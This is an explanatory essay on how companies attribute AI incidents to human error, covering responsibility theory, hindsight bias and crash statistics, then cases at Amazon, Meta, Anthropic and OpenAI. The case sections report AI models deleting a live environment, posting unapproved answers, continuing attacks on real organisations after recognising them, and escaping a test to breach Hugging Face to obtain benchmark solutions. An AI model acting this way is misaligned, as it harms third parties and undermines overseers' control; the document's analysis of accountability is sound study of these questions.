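# Attributing AI Failures to Human Error: Control, Blame and Accountability

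## What does it mean to call an AI failure human error?

Human error is a judgement, made after an event, that a person's act or omission departed from what was expected and contributed to the harm. Investigators have long used the term to explain plane crashes, medication mistakes and industrial accidents, and companies now use it for failures involving artificial intelligence. Attributing a failure means naming a person, a system or an organisation as its cause, and this affects what is done about it. A company that decides a careless employee caused an outage will probably retrain or dismiss the employee, but if it decides the cause was badly chosen permissions, someone has to change them.

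AI agents complicate the question because they take actions, such as running commands on a computer, without a person performing each one. A person may supervise the agent and approve its commands, but the agent composes them, so a harmful command usually results from both the agent's output and a human decision.

Suppose an engineer at an online retailer asks a coding agent to repair a fault in the payment software. The agent works under her login, which can change the live customer database as well as the test copy. Over an afternoon it asks her to approve sixty commands, and she approves them all, most within seconds. One of them deletes the live database, and the shop is offline for ten hours. The retailer writes in its incident report that the cause was "user error". Amazon gave a similar explanation for a real incident involving its coding agent Kiro.

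Three parties were involved. The engineer is the operator, the person who uses, supervises or approves the actions of an automated system while it runs. The AI company that built the agent is the developer. The retailer is the deployer, which put the agent to use and set the conditions of its use. By "user" the retailer means the engineer, but "human" could cover many other people, including the administrator who gave her login access to the live database, the manager who decided that one person's approval was enough, and the designers at the AI company who made a request to delete a database look like the other fifty-nine requests. Arguments about road safety have the same ambiguity, so people can look at the same crashes and disagree about how many to blame on humans. In Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022), an interview with the head of a US safety agency, the interviewer mentioned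 advocates who blame humans for 100% of crashes, because they count engineers, carmakers and policymakers, and others who put the figure at zero, because they regard crashes as systemic.

### Four claims in one phrase

Even when the human in question is the engineer, "user error" is ambiguous. It can mean that her approval was one cause of the deletion, that it was the main cause, that she was at fault because she did something she should not have done, or that she should lose her job or money as a result. The log of her approvals supports the claim that she was one of the causes, but it does not settle the other claims.

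*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to distinguish between such claims. Following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, it separates causal, role, legal and moral responsibility and sets out what must be true for each.

Porter and colleagues assess causal responsibility with the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. In the example, the set might contain the agent's delete command, the login that permitted it, the absence of a second check and the engineer's approval. If any one of these were missing, the rest would not produce the deletion. The engineer's approval therefore passes the test, and so does the retailer's decision about access. The test does not rank causes, and Porter and colleagues chose it partly because it avoids disputes about which cause matters most.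 A company that calls user error *the* cause is ranking the causes itself and needs a further reason for doing so.

Role responsibility concerns the tasks and duties that come with a position. The engineer's task was to check commands. Porter and colleagues ask whether such a task is clear, suited to its context, achievable with the person's abilities and support, and compatible with their other duties. They consider it unrealistic, for example, to expect a driver to take over instantaneously from an automated car. Expecting the engineer to check sixty commands in an afternoon, with a manager waiting for the repair, may be unrealistic too. The retailer and the AI company also had roles, as the retailer controlled access and the AI company designed the approval screen.

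Legal responsibility depends on the branch of law. To prove negligence in common-law countries, a claimant has to show that someone owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm within the scope of that duty. An employer can also be liable for an employee's wrong, so the retailer could still be liable if the engineer were found negligent. The agent cannot be liable, because no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person.

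Porter and colleagues hold a person morally responsible only if they were a cause, could in practice have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. To deserve blame, the person must also have fallen short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. The engineer could have refused the command. Whether she could have foreseen the deletion depends on details that the phrase "user error" leaves out. She has little excuse if the approval screen displayed the words "delete" and "live database", but a fairly good one if it displayed only the file name of a script the agent had written a minute earlier.

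Causation is necessary but not sufficient for legal or moral responsibility, so an investigator who knows that "she approved it" still needs evidence about duty, choice and knowledge to conclude that "she is to blame."

Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. (Porter and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for deserving moral sanction.) The engineer answers to her manager, the retailer to its customers and perhaps to a regulator, and the AI company to the retailer. People can owe an explanation without being at fault. The administrator who set up the login may have followed company policy exactly and still have to explain why the policy allowed an agent access to live data.

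### Active failures and latent conditions

In safety research, the engineer's click would be an active failure, and the arrangements around it would be latent conditions. The psychologist James Reason (2000), in *Human error*, traced nearly all accidents to a combination of the two. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, and their effect is usually immediate and short-lived. Latent conditions are weaknesses that existed before the operator acted, and they come from the decisions of designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers. AHRQ's *Latent Error (or Latent Condition)*, an entry in a US health agency's patient-safety glossary, gives the example of a nurse who programs an infusion pump wrongly. The nurse's mistake is an active failure, and the hospital's habit of stocking several types of pump, which makes that mistake more likely, is the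 latent condition.

In the retailer's case, the approval is the active failure. The broad login, the missing second check and the uninformative screen are latent conditions that were also present on every earlier afternoon when nothing went wrong. Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. Harm gets through only when holes in many slices line up.

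He added that the decisions behind latent conditions need not have been mistakes. Giving engineers broad access, for example, may have been sensible when only engineers typed the commands. He also noted that people can find and repair latent conditions before an accident, whereas the particular slip that will trigger one is hard to predict. An organisation that looks only at the active failure therefore leaves in place the conditions it could have fixed in advance.

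Reason wrote that organisations stop at the individual's error because blaming a person is emotionally more satisfying than blaming an institution, and because it suits managers to separate a person's unsafe act from any institutional responsibility. The operator's act is also the easiest to see, since it comes last. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system over which they had limited control.

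### A judgement made after the event

Some safety researchers distrust the category of human error itself. Woods, Dekker and Cook (2010), in *Behind Human Error*, treat "human error" as a label that people attach to an act once they know its outcome. They want investigators to look for the "second story" of why the act made sense to the person at the time.

The engineer approved sixty commands that afternoon, all in much the same way. If the database had survived, nobody would have gone back to the log and marked any approval as an error. An observer could have recorded what she read and how long she took, but could not have recorded an error without a standard to compare her conduct with. The reviewer supplies that standard afterwards, knowing which command did the damage.

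Knowing the outcome may distort the comparison. The classic evidence is *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff. In one experiment, he gave students in Jerusalem a short passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, with four possible outcomes. One group of twenty read only the passage. Four other groups of twenty read the same passage plus a final sentence stating one of the outcomes as fact. For three of these groups, the sentence was false. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the passage.

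Students who did not know the result gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, compared with 57.2% among those who had read that the British won. The probability given to a Gurkha victory, which never happened, rose from 21.3% to 38.4% among students who believed it had. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across six versions of the experiment, which used four different events. The probability rose in every comparison, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

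Knowing the outcome also changed which facts the students considered relevant. In a Hebrew-language version, they rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. The remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" scored 5.78 among those who believed the British had won and 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had. Similarly, a line in the retailer's log that looked routine at three o'clock could look like a warning at six. In further experiments, Fischhoff found that people who knew the outcome overestimated how much they would have known without it and how much others had known. A reviewer who writes that the engineer "should have seen" the danger is making the same kind of judgement.

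The evidence is less solid than the paper's fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the work. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, but attempts in 2024 and 2025 failed. Fischhoff's participants were also students who read only about 150 words, whereas investigators have logs and weeks to study them. He conceded, too, that an outcome can carry real information. The retailer can learn from the deletion that its agent was able to delete the live database, but nobody can learn from it what the engineer could have known at the moment of approval. The experiments are a good reason to check an incident review for hindsight bias, but they don't show how much to discount its findings.

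### Errors against a known rule

Some acts, however, break a rule that the person knew, and nobody needs hindsight to see it. Reason accepted this. His *Understanding adverse events* (1995) separates errors, which are problems in handling information, from violations, which are problems of motivation. His later paper gives the example of the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, where operators wrongly violated plant procedures and switched off one safety system after another. He still saw a place for blame, but wanted organisations to agree on where the line runs between blameless and blameworthy acts. He cited aviation maintenance, where about 90% of quality lapses were judged blameless.

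The reply has real force in a slightly different case. Suppose the retailer had a written rule that no agent may touch the live database until a second engineer has reviewed the plan. The engineer had trained on the rule and followed it the week before, but skipped the review this time to get home early. "User error" is then a fair description of her conduct, because the standard existed before the outcome and she knew it.

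Human error is still an incomplete explanation of the failure, even if the operator knew the rule she broke. Reason counted unworkable procedures among the latent conditions, so an investigator would want to know whether a second engineer was ever available and whether managers had tolerated the shortcut for months. A login that lets one person bypass the rule is also one of the causes, however much blame she deserves. Her knowledge of the rule can settle whether she was at fault, but not whether others were too or whose fault mattered most.

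### How a count of human error comes about

Statistics seem to make these arguments unnecessary, because if human error causes nearly all accidents, a company that blames the operator is probably right. The best-known figure of this kind, from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is that human error causes 94% of road crashes.

For its *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), NHTSA sent researchers to crash scenes between 2005 and 2007, usually before the police had cleared them. For each crash, the researchers identified a critical event, such as a car leaving its lane, and normally assigned one "critical reason" for it. They recorded other factors, such as fatigue and conversation, separately. A later NHTSA fact sheet, *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), defines the critical reason as the immediate reason for the critical event, "often the last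 failure in the causal chain". From a sample of 5,470 crashes, the agency estimated that the critical reason lay with the driver in 94%, the vehicle in 2% and the environment in 2%, and was unknown in 2%.

Because the researchers recorded only one critical reason per crash, the last failure before it, drivers were always likely to account for most of them. If a driver braked too late on a badly designed bend, the critical reason was assigned to the driver. The researchers also inferred vehicle problems mainly from the outside, without detailed inspections, so they could detect a worn tyre far more easily than an electronic fault. NHTSA warned in the same fact sheet against reading the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as an assignment of fault. The agency's revised edition, *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2018), repeated the warning more often and added a section on the limits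 of the data.

People repeated the figure without the warning. NHTSA itself wrote on its automated vehicles web page that "94% of serious crashes are due to human error", according to an Associated Press report in TTNews, *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*. A Maine resident sent the 2015 fact sheet to the state legislature to oppose vehicle safety inspections, arguing that mechanical failure causes only 2% of accidents, although the survey had barely examined the vehicles' internal parts.

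In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, called the claim misleading and asked the government to drop it. She told the Associated Press that it "relieves everybody else of responsibility". NHTSA removed the figure within days, according to Streetsblog. Homendy told the site that makers of automated vehicles had been using the figure to argue that their cars would solve the problem. She believed drivers do have a responsibility to make safe decisions, but objected that planners, designers, engineers and regulators were being left out.

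Other studies have reported similar percentages but measured different things. Stanford CIS (2013) lists a 1980 British study in which driver error, pedestrian error or impairment was the "main" contributory factor in 95% of crashes, and a 2001 US study in which a driver's behavioural error "caused or contributed to" 99%. Being the main factor is a much stricter criterion than having contributed at all, so the similar percentages corroborate each other less than they seem to.

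The same counting rule would give an even more lopsided result for AI agents. If an agent has to ask permission before every command, a human approval comes just before every destructive command. A survey that recorded the last human act in each incident would attribute close to 100% of them to the user, even if the approval screens had hidden what the commands would do.

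## What have AI companies said about the causes of their incidents?

The engineer in the example was the last person to act before the harm, and her employer blamed her. Amazon and Meta gave similar explanations for three real incidents in 2025 and 2026. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's models caused harm during security tests in which nobody approved each action, so there was no operator to blame for the last step. Anthropic pointed mainly to mistakes in the set-up of its tests, while OpenAI stressed how its models behaved.

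| Incident | Cause the company stressed | What else it admitted | Repairs | Still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon: cloud outage, December 2025 | "User error", meaning misconfigured access controls | An AI tool played a part, and an employee had broader permissions than expected | Mandatory peer review for access to live systems, plus other safeguards | Whether the agent's decision was a cause, how serious the outage was, and whether there was a second one |
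| Amazon: retail outages, March 2026 | "User error" in the one incident that involved AI | The engineer followed wrong advice from an AI tool, and Amazon's systems let the error spread | Updated internal guidance | How far AI contributed to a longer run of incidents, and whether Amazon introduced a new approval rule |
| Meta: internal data exposure, March 2026 | An engineer who acted on an AI agent's answer without further checks | The agent had supplied the answer | Revoked permissions and a review of how Meta deploys agents, according to one unsourced report | Whether the agent "took action" by posting its answer |
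| Anthropic: three intrusions during tests, disclosed July 2026 | Test environments with an internet connection they should not have had | Weak checks and monitoring, and model conduct that fell short | Tighter control of tests and vendors, more monitoring, more training of models | How much the models' conduct mattered |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | Models "hyperfocused" on solving a test | OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off, and its monitoring needed strengthening | Stricter infrastructure controls, better monitoring, work on alignment | Whether the main failure lay in the models or in OpenAI's precautions |

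Some of the difference in candour between the companies may come from format, because a short rebuttal leaves less room for admissions. Amazon and Meta responded in a few sentences or paragraphs to press reports that drew on unnamed employees and internal papers. Anthropic and OpenAI published long accounts of their own.

### Amazon's cloud outage

In mid-December 2025, an outage hit AWS Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), use to track their spending. The Financial Times later reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Decoder, the newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter and reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* added that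 the outage mainly affected China.

Amazon replied on its website that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It argued that a misconfigured role (the set of permissions attached to a login) could cause the same problem with any developer tool or with manual work. Engadget reported that the company also called it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved". Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, but that the employee had "broader permissions than expected", which made this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

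The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. In its post, Amazon did not deny that Kiro had deleted the environment, or mention Kiro at all. It mainly disputed the reported scale of the event, writing that it affected one service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* quoted an AWS spokesperson's reply to Reuters calling the event "brief", but Amazon gave no duration of its own to compare with the 13 hours.

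Amazon's account and the Financial Times report flatly contradict each other only over a second incident. Several employees told the newspaper that AI tools had been at the centre of at least two disruptions in recent months. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both could be right if the other disruption happened outside AWS, but neither side published enough detail to check this.

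"User error" is a strange name for a misconfigured role, which in Reason's terms is a latent condition. Amazon did not say who set the permissions, and it may have been the engineer working with Kiro or an administrator who had never used it. Amazon also did not say whether anyone had knowingly approved the deletion. If someone had, the case for user error would be much stronger.

Amazon is right that the permissions would have let any tool cause the outage. A person using the same login could have deleted the environment by hand. But the outage also required a decision to delete it, and a human engineer with the same task might have chosen a smaller repair. To justify the words "not AI", Amazon would need evidence about how that decision was made, for example that the engineer had told Kiro to start from scratch.

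Amazon also had a commercial reason to prefer "user error" to "AI error" as the explanation, because an AI error would count against a product it wants other companies to trust. It would bear responsibility as an organisation whichever cause it named, since it developed Kiro, deployed it and employed the person using it. Its commercial interest is a reason to want more evidence than a press statement, though it doesn't make the explanation false.

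Amazon's fix addressed more than the cause it had given. The company introduced mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. A second reviewer can catch an overly broad permission, but also a bad plan, whether a person or an agent came up with it. Amazon could therefore have adopted the same rule even if it had accepted the Financial Times account in full.

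### Amazon's retail outages

In March 2026 Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week. Fortune (2026) reported that during one of them, shoppers could not check out or see account information and prices for six hours. The Financial Times obtained a briefing note for a meeting Amazon called with engineers about the outages. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning the damage spread widely, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), which carried the newspaper's report, also quoted a line about "novel GenAI usage for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established".

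Somebody removed the reference to AI before the meeting. Fortune reported that the Financial Times had seen both versions. Six days later, a second Fortune article (2026) noted that CNBC had also reported the deletion.

Amazon responded that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that in the one case "the cause was unrelated to AI". It said its systems had "allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact than it should have". The same response explained that the engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

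These two statements are hard to reconcile if "cause" has its ordinary meaning. If the tool had given correct advice, the engineer who followed it would presumably not have made the mistake. The advice was one of several necessary conditions, along with the old wiki page, the engineer's trust in the answer and the systems that let the effects spread. Amazon may have meant that the AI tool neither wrote the faulty code nor made the change. That would be a much narrower claim than "unrelated to AI", and a fair correction to any report that AI-written code took the site down. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* noted Amazon's point about AI-generated code but still treated the week as an example of a large company having trouble with its deployment of AI.

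The line may have been deleted because a manager found it embarrassing, or because the teams looked into the outages after the first draft and found that AI had played a part in only one. In the second case, removing it was ordinary editing. The draft and Amazon's reply also cover different periods. According to Fortune, the draft described a pattern going back to the third quarter of the previous year, whereas Amazon's reply covered outages "over the course of a week", so both could be right. An outsider would need the incident records for the whole period and the reasons for the edit to decide between these explanations.

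Accounts of the fix also conflict. The Financial Times reported that senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied adding approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools and said it had fixed the problem and updated its internal guidance. The denial is consistent with the peer review Amazon had announced after the December outage, because that rule covered access to live AWS systems regardless of which tool an engineer used. Updated guidance is the weakest fix in the five cases. It might correct the wiki page or tell engineers to double-check an AI tool's answers, but it does little about systems that let one person's mistake spread, which Amazon had named as part of the problem.

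### Meta's data exposure

Meta's incident, also in March 2026, began when an employee asked a technical question on an internal forum. Another engineer used an in-house AI agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted an answer to the forum without that engineer's approval. An employee acted on the answer, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could see large amounts of company and user data they were not authorised to view. Meta rated the incident "SEV1", its second-highest severity level. Jyoti Mann broke the story in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, using internal communications and an incident report.

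Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton told The Verge that no user data had been mishandled. According to NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data*, she also said the employee had been "fully aware" of dealing with a bot, citing a disclaimer in the footer and the employee's own reply. She said the agent had only answered a question, and that the exposure would not have happened "had the engineer that acted on that known better, or did other checks".

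Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* described this as shifting the blame to human error. Clayton did not use that phrase, but her remark fits the definition because she compared the engineer's conduct with what a better-informed or more careful engineer would have done.

The remark is probably true as a statement about causes, since an engineer who checked the answer might well have caught the mistake. Clayton mentioned only the engineer, but the same reasoning applies to everyone else involved. The exposure would also not have happened if the agent had given correct advice, or perhaps if it had waited for approval and the second engineer had spotted the error. Meta could have made it impossible for one employee's change to open so much data to so many people.

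The disclaimer she mentioned shows only that the engineer knew the answer came from a machine. To find fault, Meta would also need to show that the engineer had reason to doubt this particular answer and a practical way to check it. The Tech Portal's *Rogue Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data to engineers* (2026) reported that the person who asked the question was also the person who acted on the answer. If so, the engineer may have asked because they did not know how to do the task, and "known better" is an odd standard to apply to someone who had come to the forum for help.

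Clayton and the press also used "action" in different senses. When Mann wrote that the agent had triggered the alert "by taking action without approval", she meant that it had posted the answer. Clayton meant changes to Meta's systems, which a person made. The distinction matters because someone can check a wrong answer before acting on it, while a wrong command may take effect before anyone can check it. But the agent's post also skipped a check, because it reached the forum before the engineer who had requested the analysis approved it.

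It is unclear what Meta fixed. The Tech Portal wrote that the company had revoked unintended permissions and reviewed its procedures for deploying agents, but it named no source, and neither NDTV nor Futurism mentioned any fixes. If the report is right, Meta internally treated access and deployment as part of the problem, while its spokesperson talked about the engineer.

### Anthropic, Irregular and the open connection

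On 30 July 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude, its AI model, had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in response to OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents across six runs, the earliest in April. Two of the organisations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third.

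The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional company's machines. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding with Irregular, the Israeli security company that supplied the test environments. When Claude came across real systems, it mostly treated them as part of the exercise.

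Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", but added that the line between the two is not perfectly sharp. A harness is the software that surrounds a model and connects it to its tools. An operational failure is a fault in how people set up, connect or monitor a system. In an alignment failure, the model itself behaves in ways its developers did not intend.

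Good evidence supports the operational part. The connection was open, so Claude did not have to break out of anything, and it had instructions to attack. Anthropic also listed precautions it and Irregular could have taken, including testing every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs in real time and reading transcripts more thoroughly. It thought a prompt stating which systems were off limits would probably have prevented the problem.

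But the three models involved behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real, and a configuration error cannot explain that:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning, in all four of its runs, that it had reached a real system. It continued each time.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then talked itself into believing that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026, and released harmful code that ran on 15 real systems.
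- An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, although by then it had already gained access.

Anthropic conceded that the lengths Mythos 5 went to "fall short of ideal behavior", whatever the model believed, and promised more training in this area. It was less thorough about Opus 4.7. It reported that in two of the four runs, the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Later in the same post, Anthropic used this reasoning to explain every run in which a model recognised a real system and kept going, but it didn't say how Opus 4.7 had reasoned in the other two runs. The omission matters because a mistaken belief is Anthropic's main stated reason for not calling this an alignment failure.

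Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the newest model was the one that stopped, but warned that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. Both the scenarios and the models differed. For now, the classification rests on Anthropic's own reading of its transcripts, though the company said it would publish one of them with light redactions and was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

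Anthropic wrote that many factors had contributed but that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It linked this approach to blameless review, the practice of looking for causes in the system without punishing individuals. By saying "as if", Anthropic committed to making repairs without admitting sole fault. As a result, it took on the task of checking its vendors' work, when it could have only asked Irregular to fix the environment.

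Meta took another approach when it disclosed its own incident a week later. Its model had also reached the internet during a test that Irregular ran, and had hacked an organisation. Meta blamed a blunder by its evaluation partner, according to Moon (2026), in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*. Meta may have been right about the immediate cause, but Anthropic's list of missed precautions raises the question of whether a company in this position had checked the environment before running its model there.

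Irregular published its own review on 14 August. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, found it heavy on "marketing spin" and objected that its ambiguous language made several compromises sound like one, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). The article also criticised Irregular for not giving the total number of tests that ended in a real attack.

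Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, discussed the incidents again at a conference in London on 3 November 2026 (date from EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, 2026). Bloomberg reported him as saying that they resulted from human error and time pressure at his company. "Human error" is Bloomberg's paraphrase; it quoted Lahav as describing "a misunderstanding due to an error". He said this had left the isolation controls misconfigured, and he blamed the configuration rather than any attempt by the models to subvert safeguards.

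Unlike Amazon and Meta in their statements about employees, Lahav described an error by people who had configured a system before it ran. That makes his account more informative, as does his mention of time pressure, because other staff would make similar mistakes if rushed. But Bloomberg did not report where the pressure came from. Irregular may have taken on too much work, or AI companies may have wanted results before a release date. These problems would need different fixes, and correcting the setting would not solve either of them.

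He called the fix "very straightforward" and said that Irregular had solved the problem "during the same day where everything happened". For Anthropic's incidents, at least, that can only mean the day of discovery, because they began in April and nobody noticed them until late July. The setting was evidently easy to correct, but it took about three months to notice that it was wrong, and better monitoring would address that delay.

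### OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach

In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into its infrastructure. Hugging Face did not know at the time which model was behind the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI said the models were its own.

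OpenAI (2026) attributed a break-in at Hugging Face to "a combination of OpenAI models", including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had been using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well the models could carry out cyberattacks. It wrote that they were "hyperfocused" on solving the benchmark and went to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". The models left the test environment and broke in to obtain the solutions.

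Two differences from Anthropic's case make an alignment failure more plausible here. OpenAI's environment gave the models no direct internet access, so they had to defeat its restrictions to get out. Anthropic stressed this difference when it compared the two companies' incidents. OpenAI also did not suggest that the models had mistaken Hugging Face for part of a simulation. It said they were looking for secret information they could use to cheat.

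OpenAI's account also covered many of its own decisions. The models had "reduced cyber refusals", meaning they were less likely than usual to refuse requests for help with attacks. OpenAI had intentionally left off the safeguards it uses for released products to measure the models' full abilities. It planned to improve the models' alignment, protections during tests, and monitoring. It also tightened its infrastructure configuration, which slowed research somewhat, and shut down the prototype.

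The press simplified this account. WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* used the word "rogue", which does not appear in OpenAI's post. Several experts then objected to the idea of a rogue AI. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that "it is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards" and that the model had followed its instructions. He thought that talk of an agent acting on its own deflected some criticism from the company. Woodward, the critic of Irregular's review, also denied in Scientific American that this was "really running amok".

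The computer scientist Cal Newport argued that the incident revealed nothing surprising about the models, because systems built for ExploitGym are designed to get round restrictions and break into servers. He blamed OpenAI's "sloppiness". He pointed out that the benchmark requires a model to plan and act without any human in the loop, whereas programmers normally supervise coding agents closely. On this view, safety depended entirely on the precautions around the test, because no operator was supervising the model. A writer for the security company ESET similarly concluded in WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* that autonomous hacking makes human oversight more important.

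The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Hugging Face Incident* took the other side. It accepted that the AI was in some sense doing what it was told, since OpenAI had asked it to solve a problem and presumably had not forbidden hacking other AI companies for the answer. But the post considered this a typical case of misalignment rather than a defence against that charge. Developers cannot list every unacceptable method in advance, so they need models that avoid some methods without being explicitly told to.

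This objection counts against Cools's claim that the model only followed instructions, since an instruction to solve a test does not normally permit an attack on an outside company. It is weaker against Newport's complaint, because OpenAI knew it was running capable models with reduced refusals on a task that rewards breaking in. A company can be careless in containing a misaligned model, and it should take more care the more it suspects misalignment.

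In late August OpenAI published a technical report that added to the evidence that its precautions were inadequate. A monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Staff traced the activity to agents communicating through an improvised message board, and those on call decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI had not mentioned the alert in its July post.

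That decision is the closest thing to an operator's error in the Hugging Face case, though Fischhoff's experiments are a reason not to judge it by what followed. A fair judgement would depend on what the alert showed, whether OpenAI had given its on-call staff a rule for when to halt a test, and whether they could halt one without a manager's agreement. The alert is stronger evidence about OpenAI as an organisation, because it had weeks in which someone could have looked again.

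### What turns on the label

An operational failure calls for better configuration, narrower permissions, closer monitoring or more time for the people doing the work. An alignment failure calls for changes to the model, usually through training. The label therefore affects which team fixes the problem and which risks remain afterwards. If Anthropic only closed the internet connection, Opus 4.7 would still be inclined to continue after recognising a real target, and the same behaviour would reappear the next time a connection was left open. Retraining the model alone would leave the environment unchecked when a later model had a different flaw.

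Both companies promised to fix both their operations and their models' conduct, which is hard to square with treating either incident as purely an operational failure or purely a model failure. Claude could not have reached the three organisations from a properly sealed environment, so there was an operational failure. But even in the open environment, the harm would probably have been smaller if the model had stopped at the first sign of a real system, so its conduct contributed too. In OpenAI's case, a model that stayed within its test would have left Hugging Face alone even with the safeguards off, and tighter containment or a halt in June might have prevented the breach with the same models.

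The two labels do not cover every possible cause. Meta's agent and Amazon's AI tool gave wrong answers, which a model can do through inaccuracy even when nothing is wrong with its goals. The remedy might be a better model or, in Amazon's case, an up-to-date wiki. Kiro's decision to delete an environment might have been poor judgement or a reasonable reading of a badly worded request, and Amazon did not publish enough to tell which. The label "user error" hides this question because it directs attention to the employee before anyone has established what the AI tool did wrong.

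The balance between the two kinds of repair may also shift. Lahav and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, have argued that the best way to measure some models' hacking abilities may be to give them controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet, according to Bloomberg. Anthropic also called for a discussion of how to weigh realism against risk. If testers give models internet access, they can no longer rely on a sealed environment to contain a model that keeps going despite signs that its target is real. They would have to depend more on monitoring, firm limits on what the model can reach, and the model stopping on its own.

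## How much control do the people who get blamed have?

Meta's engineer could have checked the agent's answer, and OpenAI's on-call staff could have halted the test when the alert came in. Whether they could realistically have done so depends on how much effective control they had, meaning the authority, information, time and ability to change the outcome. A person can be formally in charge and still lack any of these, as the engineer at the online retailer might have:

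- Authority is the power to stop or change what the system does. The engineer can refuse a command, but she may have no say over which login the agent uses, and refusing achieves little if her manager overrules her.
- Information means knowing what the system is about to do and what will follow from it. She lacks it if the approval screen shows only the name of a script.
- Time has to be long enough to understand the situation and act before the harm occurs. If each request takes five minutes to read properly, sixty of them take five hours, which is more than an afternoon.
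- Ability includes skill and being in a fit state to use it. An engineer who rarely works with databases may read the command and not realise that nobody can undo it. A database specialist may miss it at the end of a long shift.

A person's control is structurally reduced when the design of the system or the job limits it. Anyone in the same position would be affected, so replacing the person would change little. An engineer who ignored a clear warning, however, had control and failed to use it.

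Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose a similar list for human oversight, in which a person monitors a system and can correct or stop it. They consider an overseer effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is close to authority, but it requires more than formal permission. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work, but they count unattractive options, so a worker who can halt a production line has causal power even if halting it is expensive. Epistemic access is equivalent to information.

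They treat time pressure as something that undermines epistemic access and, in extreme cases, causal power (for example, when a person has only a split second to override an output), so time is not a separate condition on their list. They also leave out competence, because a competent person knows what to do and can do it, which the other conditions already cover. Self-control means being able to choose a course of action and follow through, which includes staying attentive. Keeping time separate is useful in incident reviews, because a log shows how many seconds an operator had, while reviewers have to infer what she understood.

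Effective control does not require fitting intentions. An engineer who wanted to destroy the database could have complete control over whether it survived. She would be a useless overseer, but Sterz and colleagues would still hold her morally responsible, since responsibility requires only the other three conditions in their account. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, so an operator will often have had only partial control.

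### The ironies of automation

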